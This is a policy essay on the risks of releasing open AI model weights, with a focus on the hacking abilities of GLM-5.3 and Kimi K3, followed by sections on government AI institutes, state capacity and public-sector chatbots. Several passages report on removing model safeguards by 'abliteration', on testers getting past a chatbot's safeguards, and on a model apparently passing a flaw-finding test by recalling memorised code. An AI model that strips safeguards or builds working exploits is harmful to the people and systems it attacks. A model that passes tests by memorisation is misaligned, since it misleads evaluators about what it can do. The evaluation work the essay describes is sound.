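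A private test in November found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Almost free Chinese AI models rival the top American ones") describes how the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent. On the harder network, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 or $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

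### Applying the framework to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a harder case for supporters of open release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called it the most capable open model for cybersecurity so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

*Threat.* Consider a moderately skilled criminal who reads about a newly disclosed browser flaw and wants to exploit it before people install the fix.

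Criminals were already exploiting disclosed software vulnerabilities before they had capable AI. The Estonian working group put the average time from disclosure to attack at five days in 2023.

*Existing defenses.* Most browsers update themselves within days, unlike devices that need someone to install each fix.

*Evidence of added risk.* Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, built 56. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it produced no attack that ran the attacker's own code on any of the 41 tasks. Anthropic also gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined the flaws into a working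 attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in these findings, but the security firm Irregular also got its strongest result for an open model from GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 multistage attacks. Anthropic's Chrome experiment still did not measure how long the same people would have taken with older tools, a comparison the framework requires.

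*Ease of defense.* Besides installing updates, defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws before attackers do. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that it and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When Z.ai announced the model, it had made only 53 of them public and was notifying the affected projects. Maintainers face the same labor shortage as with Project Glasswing.

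GLM-5.3 may be less capable on unfamiliar software. Irregular also asked it to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. But memory probably does not explain all of the model's success. In a test on newly created web applications, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, GLM-5.3 found 86 percent of the flaws in a typical run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. The firm that ran the test sells AI security services and did not include Anthropic's models.

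The framework suggests that GLM-5.3 adds a real risk for organizations that are slow to install fixes and a much smaller one for people whose browsers update overnight. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that its release made possible, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

### The case against release

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can change the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because other people can copy the weights and run the model on private machines. The developer therefore cannot undo the release if it misjudged the marginal risk.

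Removing safeguards also takes few resources. During safety training, a model learns internal patterns that identify harmful requests. A technique called abliteration finds those patterns in the weights and cancels them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a small Meta model's safety score fell from 97 to about 3 out of 100 after abliteration in tests by the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism. Open models with safeguards intact scored about as well as closed ones. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertising models without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists using such models, apart from one extremist chatbot, and its test did not measure whether the answers would help anyone carry out an attack.

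The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it after they download it. Anthropic discovered that customers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported their accounts. If those customers had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would have had no records to examine. The absence of known terrorist use is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

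Models can also become more dangerous after release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 much more, keeping the same base model. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough computers and expertise could have tried the same. A test on the day of release measures only what the model can do before anyone improves it.

Critics also object that the baseline in the marginal-risk framework keeps rising. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in June and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July. Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM-5.3 in August. Suppose a regulator blocked only models that scored at least 25 points higher than the best existing open model. It would approve both Kimi K3, which added 8 points, and GLM-5.3, which added about 22. Yet the best open model's score would have risen by 30 points in about three months, more than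 the regulator would allow from a single release.

Each comparison would still be correct, since blocking GLM-5.3 would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. The mistake is to use the latest release as the only baseline. A regulator could also compare each new model with what the public had a year earlier, and ask whether defenses had improved as much as the models since then.

These objections matter most in biology, where the harm may be irreversible. AISI cautions that its findings about hacking do not carry over to other abilities, so even a reassuring result in cybersecurity would not justify publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities.

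### Where governments stand

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan endorsed open models, but Chinese companies lead in releasing them. Chinese models process about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to National Law Review. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House prefers banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. Officials have also considered sanctions on Chinese developers and legal liability for American companies that host their models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

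Many American companies oppose restrictions on open models. In July, 25 companies and other organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter defending open weights, and more than 70 had later signed it. Many signatories make money from open models or would like to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI eventually signed too, although The Decoder relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models.

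Two proposals from late 2026 would give the American government more power over releases of any kind:

- *Advance approval.* A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it remains in committee.
- *Court orders.* Anthropic has shared a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. For an open model, the order would have to come before publication to do much good.

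China may restrict its own exports first. On October 16, it proposed controls on models that exceed certain thresholds, including 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The controls would not cover online access to many AI services. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so a successor of that size would qualify. The comment period ended on November 15. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, though what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical good, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Strict final rules would weaken a common argument against American restrictions, that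 Chinese companies will publish equally capable models anyway.

The European Union regulates open models more lightly unless they are very powerful. Its AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

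### Between open and closed

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights rather than withhold them permanently. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

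The two-week delay before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights gave defenders little time, since the serious flaws that maintainers fixed in Project Glasswing took that long on average. The model was also available through Z.ai's own services from the day of the announcement, so criminals could use it while the weights were still private. After the release, users could remove any safeguards Z.ai had added. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had limited the model to vetted defenders and waited until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws it had found. A deadline would still be necessary, or one unresponsive project could block a release forever.

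The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the developers would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats. Defenders could plan around the schedule. But the institute admits that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy a company's best work.

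Such evaluations should cover the model people will have after release. Testers should remove the safeguards and give the model extra training in hacking or biology, as a determined attacker might. They also need enough time, and someone must have the power to act on the results. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released their preliminary findings on July 23, based largely on one set of tasks and one simulated network. Neither institute had any authority over a Chinese company, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights.

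## Can governments build the expertise the agenda depends on?

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and American institutes had engineers who could test it within a week. Most of the resilience agenda requires more from governments than engineers who can test models. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say a government would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies, build early warning systems, and quickly tell hospitals and utilities how to protect themselves. They concede that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks." They blame decades of accumulating veto points, where someone can block a decision, and steady growth in the procedures officials must follow.

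Narayanan and Kapoor think this weakness is one reason restriction is tempting. A president can restrict a few AI companies without waiting for Congress, for instance by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Resilience depends on Congress, many agencies and thousands of local organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, because the country will need it for later technologies too.

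But a government without expertise also makes bad decisions about which models to restrict. In June 2026, the White House restricted Mythos less than two weeks after setting up its voluntary review of new models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that officials were reacting to a vulnerability that, according to Anthropic, many openly available models shared. If Anthropic was right, the restriction provided very little protection. Weak state capacity is therefore a problem for both approaches, because it slows down resilience work and makes restrictions arbitrary.

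### What a government needs

State capacity is a government's ability to decide, hire, buy, build and enforce competently. Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to sabotage water-treatment plants. The government needs people who can find out whether it can, and those people need access to the model and enough computing power to test it thoroughly. If the developer refuses access, the government needs legal authority to require it. The government must also be able to buy outside help, and protective software for the plants, before the threat arrives. Someone with power then has to read the test results and act on them.

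A government can have some of these abilities and lack others. It needs both excellent engineers and access to developers' models, such as a legal right to inspect them, because either is little use without the other. It also needs computing power, which is easy to overlook. In July, AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

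### Three institutes compared

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each created an office to examine advanced AI. The American one, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| | Britain's AISI | America's CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists |
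| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines |
| Unreleased models | Voluntary access | Voluntary access | Developers must report very large models, but the office does not routinely test them before release |
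| Effect of its findings | Companies have fixed flaws; the prime minister has changed his priorities | Apparently little influence on the June restrictions | Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |

The AI Security Institute itself supplied the figures for its technical staff and budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it counts half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years as American funding. By either estimate, the United States spends far less than Britain on examining AI products, although it has most of the leading AI companies.

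AISI also has more publicly visible results than CAISI. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI testers spent about six hours getting past the safeguards on a new OpenAI chatbot, then gave the company their results so that it could fix the problem. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several flaws that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported findings to the companies privately, where outsiders can't assess them.

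The European office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask for access to a model, including its source code, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike AISI's access, these powers do not depend on a company's goodwill. They are also new, and to use them against a well-funded company, the office will need engineers to defend its findings as well as lawyers to defend the fine.

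### What happens to the findings

AISI has an unusually direct route to the top of the British government. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced that AISI's chief technology officer would split her time between the institute and the prime minister's office and report directly to the prime minister. In late November 2026, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

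Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A cyberattack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a commentator who thinks it took both the letter and the cyberattack to get his attention. The committee may lead to new rules, but creating it did not change what any developer is allowed to do.

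CAISI had less influence even when its advice was relevant. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June restrictions, and that its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome appears to have depended more on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders than on CAISI. Nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to the center.

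It has also lacked stable leadership. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent agency has run it since. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. The halt cannot have been complete, since the joint findings on Kimi K3 came out in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

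Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The critics' fear would be easier to dismiss if the center were still publishing its findings, because outsiders could then compare them with the government's decisions.

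Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned in July that if civilian agencies could not respond to AI threats, politicians would turn to the military and intelligence services, which know their own fields well but favor secrecy and central control. In October, President Trump picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. Its other leaders include civilian officials such as the heads of the consumer-protection and federal personnel agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

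### Hiring people and losing them

Governments need skilled people to test frontier models, but AI companies want the same people and can pay them much more. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says CAISI needs money to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government between private jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such people without matching company salaries. An early page from the institute listed just over 30 technical staff, less than a third of the present number. The institute offers them unreleased models to work on and priority access to computers worth more than £1.5 billion.

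In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. They would build software, modernize data and put AI to use, so even a full intake would add few people able to evaluate a frontier model. Partner companies agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards, which helps recruitment but could also make young engineers reluctant to criticize a likely future employer's products.

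About 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to Scott Kupor, who runs its personnel office. Most of those who left were not technologists, so the totals alone don't show how much AI expertise was lost. But the government also closed 18F, a team of software specialists who helped other agencies build and buy technology. An agency that loses such people may have money for a new system but nobody who can tell whether the contractor's proposal makes sense.

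### The agency that protects infrastructure

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the closest thing the United States has to a national office for resilience. It warns organizations about attacks, catalogs software flaws that attackers are using, runs exercises and sends advisers to infrastructure operators. Narayanan and Kapoor want the government to do these tasks better.

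CISA had roughly 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and, according to press reports, lost about a third of them during the year. That September it also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passed warnings to state and local governments. Small governments that could not afford their own security teams had depended on the center for free help. Other organizations can take over some of this work, but a town with only one computer technician may not have time to look for them.

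The agency published a new strategy, *CISA 2030*, on October 26, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it promises an "aggressive, anticipatory" approach in place of passive defense. The strategy has three parts:

- *Defend* covers finding attackers sooner, sharing what is known about them, and modernizing the computers that run industrial machinery.
- *Harden* covers turning intelligence into faster alerts, and directing money to the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm.
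- *Prevail* covers emergency communications, exercises, and better-equipped advisers in CISA's ten regional offices.

CISA will start reviewing its core services within 60 days, submit a plan for carrying out the strategy within 180 days, and report on progress within a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*. Counting from publication, the plan is due by late April 2027. Open models may start solving Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, between April and July, so CISA could finish its plan at about the time ordinary criminals gain the ability it is planning for.

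A smaller workforce could still carry out some of the strategy. Faster alerts and better ranking of priorities depend mainly on good analysts and software, and AI may help with both. But sending advisers to thousands of water systems takes many people. The companies and towns that own old industrial computers would also have to pay to replace them, and CISA generally cannot order them to do so. Its emergency directives bind federal civilian agencies, but most private operators don't have to follow its advice.

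### Does procedure drain capacity?

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about procedure reflects a wider argument among people who study American government. In an influential 2019 article, *The Procedure Fetish*, University of Michigan law professor Nicholas Bagley disputes the common assumption among American lawyers that more procedure makes an agency more legitimate and harder for an industry to bend to its own interests. He argues that citizens also judge an agency by whether it protects them, and one that spends years preparing for lawsuits will often fail to do so. Large companies can hire lawyers to use every comment period and appeal, so procedure may help the companies it is supposed to restrain.

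Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and served in the Obama White House, reaches a similar view from experience with government software. In *Recoding America* (2023), she describes how rules pile up over decades until officials focus on following them and lose sight of whether the service works. Among her examples of the damage to hiring is Jack Cable, who won a Pentagon hacking contest as a teenager. When a technology team at the Defense Department wanted to recruit him, personnel officers rejected his résumé because they did not understand the programming skills it listed. He later worked for that team, and then for CISA.

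CISA's rulemaking gives Bagley some support. In March 2022, Congress told the agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. CISA proposed a rule two years later and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The delay had some value, because companies used the time to argue that the proposal covered too many of them, and they may have been right. But if the government needs more than three years to set a reporting requirement, it will struggle to keep up with a threat that changes every few months.

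Congress also faces obstacles. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year, but his bill to give the center a basis in law would provide $20 million. Transformer's sources say a House rule prevented committee members from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. FedScoop reports that the figure was lower because Obernolte withdrew his amendment, as nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Both accounts could be true, but only the House rule is a procedural problem.

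The usual reply is that procedure protects people from officials who are careless, biased or under someone's influence. A company can point out mistakes in a proposed rule before it becomes law, and a citizen refused a benefit can learn why and appeal. The economist Roger Noll and the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that procedure also helps elected politicians control agencies. If an agency must announce its plans and hear from those affected, it can't easily present Congress with a decision that is already final.

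CAISI's treatment in 2026 supports this reply. No rule prevented the White House from removing its director after four days or required anyone to explain why its reports had stopped. Companies affected by the June restrictions faced what Leicht and Phillips-Robins call unknown standards and obscure rules, and they suspect that good relations with the White House mattered as much as safety. A legal requirement to publish evaluations and give reasons for restricting a model would have made those decisions slower and probably better.

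Bagley and Pahlka have the better case on hiring and buying, where a year's delay can mean losing an engineer to a company or testing a model after its replacement has come out. Their critics are more convincing when the government wants to forbid something, because a mistake then harms people who have done nothing wrong. A government could let technical managers choose their own recruits and still require written reasons before restricting a product. Emergencies are harder, but officials could act first and face a prompt review, as the Estonian working group proposed for cyberattacks.

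### Who gives the evaluators access?

AISI depends on goodwill for its most valuable asset, access to new models. It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The British government replied that the institute was still working closely with the company and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

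Seventeen days is a long time for a tester if a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Depending on companies for access can also affect what the institute is willing to publish, because a company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time. AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, so this dependence has not stopped them from reporting problems. A legal right of access would remove the worry, but a British law might be hard to enforce against an American company if American officials told it to refuse.

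Private evaluators could do some of the work for governments. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to "independent auditors", who would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The administration has not said how it will monitor this. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what these firms see and stop using them.

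A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would make the arrangement more formal. As Transformer describes it, the center would license and oversee the auditors, and frontier developers would have to have an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A written warning that a company ignored could still matter to a court deciding who should pay for an accident or to an insurer setting a premium.

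Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help build a British industry of such firms. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect, and a common tool would lower the cost of starting a firm. AISI would help define what evaluators of critical infrastructure must be able to do. Britain's national accreditation service would then certify firms that met the standard, giving agencies a list of suppliers they could hire without assessing each one from scratch. This would do more for government purchasing than any of the hiring schemes, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge it would require politicians to widen AISI's mandate and could overstretch its staff.

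Auditors who depend on developers for their income have an incentive to be lenient. A government could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors to companies, or by charging developers a fee and paying the auditors itself. It would also need its own experts to notice a poor audit. Kapoor told the Associated Press that AI agents are difficult to audit because an agent asked to book a flight may book the right one but make a serious mistake on the way, which a check of the final booking would miss. An auditor has to see every step the agent took, and those records belong to the company.

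Outside firms can add to a government's expertise but cannot replace it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in July that neither government nor the private evaluators were ready to test models at scale before release. Both have to grow at the same time, and they will compete for some of the same people.

### How long it takes

AISI's record suggests that a well-funded team can be useful quickly but needs longer to become influential. The British government founded it in November 2023, building on a taskforce announced that April. The institute published its first test results about six months later, in May 2024. Its first broad report on trends in AI drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In April 2026, nearly two and a half years after its founding, it published findings on Mythos six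 days after Anthropic announced the model. No other foreign government body had received Mythos for safety testing.

The European timetable was similar, for different reasons. The Commission decided to create the AI Office in January 2024, and the office gained its full powers over developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Much of that time was spent waiting for legal duties to take effect. The American center is about as old as AISI, but an agency does not build capacity over time if the government keeps changing its director and does not increase its budget. The center's budget has been $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years.

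Britain is now trying to add what AISI lacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for the institute, £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats with AI, and £70 million for a center to look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. The 2026 Budget also provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If the new unit develops at AISI's pace, it will do its first useful work in the spring of 2027 and reach full strength in 2029. In an emergency before then, the government will have to rely mostly on people it already employs or can borrow from companies and universities, so it is worth deciding now whom to call.

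## What happens when governments use AI themselves?

Most officials will encounter AI as an assistant in their word processor or a chatbot on their agency's website. Supporters of the resilience agenda have several reasons to want such tools in government. AI might let a tax office answer more questions with the same staff. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are so complicated, and a government service would be more accountable for its answers. Officials who use AI might also become better at overseeing it, although there is little evidence for this.

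### Between haste and delay

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn governments against adopting AI too quickly or too slowly. They argue that governments lose trust when they rush. Their main example is a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, which they blame on inadequate testing. They also describe as dubious many uses of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. But if governments wait too long, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor think most agencies are too cautious, and they cite Bagley's criticism of procedure to support this view.

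The right amount of caution depends on the task. An official can fix a clumsy email draft in a few minutes, while a wrong decision about a disability benefit can leave someone without an income. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about regulation. A benefits agency may use software both to read scanned forms and to decide claims, but reading forms is far less risky. The agency could therefore start using the form-reading software after a short trial and test the claims software for much longer.

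### Do office assistants save time?

The British government has published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial, in which twelve government organizations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff for the last three months of 2024. Near the end, participants estimated how much time it saved them each day by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes, which would come to 13 working days a year.

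The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial and also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In it, 300 people kept diaries of the tasks they did with Copilot and estimated how long each would have taken without it. The department then counted as lost any time spent on output that nobody used or on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. These adjustments turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

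The department's estimate of the time Copilot saved largely agrees with that of the larger cross-government trial, even though its conclusion seems to contradict the trial. The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had improved productivity, but multiplying its adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded that task gives roughly 25 minutes per diary-keeper per working day. The agreement is partly luck, because the cross-government trial did not make these adjustments, and without them the diaries would give about 55 minutes.

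The studies used different measures of benefit. The Government Digital Service reported how many minutes people thought they had saved, while the business department also asked whether those minutes led to more or better work. Some staff said they spent the time on more strategic tasks, and others took training or went for a walk at lunch. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in productivity. However, the department said that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and it collected little data on them, so its result does not rule them out.

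The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarized reports more accurately and took about 13 minutes on average, compared with 42 for the others. They also made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. They were slower and less accurate at spreadsheet analysis. The groups were far too small for the results to be conclusive, but measuring only the time saved can miss a drop in quality.

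The newest of the three evaluations is the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It compared Copilot users with similar staff who did not have it, adjusting for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI.

| Evaluation | Evidence | Estimated saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 survey responses | 26 minutes a day | No comparison group |
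| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries and 11 observed workers | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task, depending on the task | Little data on productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day | Staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them; no measurements from before the trial |

The comparison group makes the 19-minute estimate the most credible of the three, but it still relies on self-reports. The trial also left out staff who deal with the public, such as those in job centers. A better trial would assign licenses at random and count finished cases, errors and complaints.

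Time saved does not measure some benefits. In the business department's interviews, a worker with a hearing disability said that Copilot's meeting notes let them relax without fear of missing something important. A department might reasonably buy licenses for such staff even if it could not justify buying them for everyone.

To know whether AI saves money, a department also has to know what its work costs. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that departments do not understand the costs of their services well enough, according to PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025). Yet the British government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year, as Dunton's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026) reports. The head of the audit office has asked who is making sure that Copilot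 licenses produce gains to offset their cost, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026).

### Answering the public

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using only the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 in a phone app over four weeks. Experts and automated tools checked the answers, counting them as accurate only if they met all the standards for published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest tests to 90 percent. The safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer.

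The chatbot answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If 90 percent of those answers are accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer. Many of the inaccurate answers are partly right.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for this kind of checking, because people who ask a question they don't know the answer to often can't tell whether the chatbot got it right. Nearly 70 percent of users found a 2023 prototype useful, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), even though early testing showed that its accuracy and safety needed work. After years of improvement, 73 percent found the chatbot useful in the latest survey, which apparently covered 45 people.

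The government officially launched the chatbot in May 2026, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British organization, tested it that month. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a good answer about tax on bank interest but a seriously misleading one about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay.

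Another question came from an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension, who asked whether they had to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No", but the answer depends on total income, and anyone with more than £35,000 may have to repay. Although the chatbot went on to suggest checking this, a hurried reader might have stopped at the first line.

The group's test suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90 percent, although the group asked far fewer questions than the government did. An average across all topics can hide poor performance on the topics where mistakes do the most harm, so the government should publish accuracy by topic and separately count the errors that could cost someone money.

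The chatbot also cannot replace other ways of getting help. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* notes that the chatbot requires a fairly recent phone or tablet and may not work properly with some assistive technology.

### Canada's tax chatbot

The Canada Revenue Agency introduced a chatbot called Charlie in 2020. By late 2025 it had cost more than C$18 million, mostly in salaries, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). When the country's auditor general asked it six questions, it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few to establish an error rate, but the result illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about delay. Charlie worked from fixed rules, and newer commercial chatbots had overtaken it. In November 2025 the agency replaced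 it with a generative version that was about 90 percent accurate in the agency's own tests.

The agency's human staff did no better on some questions. Auditors made 167 calls for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Agents accurately answered only 17 percent of general questions about individual taxes and a little over half of those about benefits and business taxes. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time would be a great improvement for those callers. Governments should therefore compare chatbots with the service people get now, as well as with perfect service.

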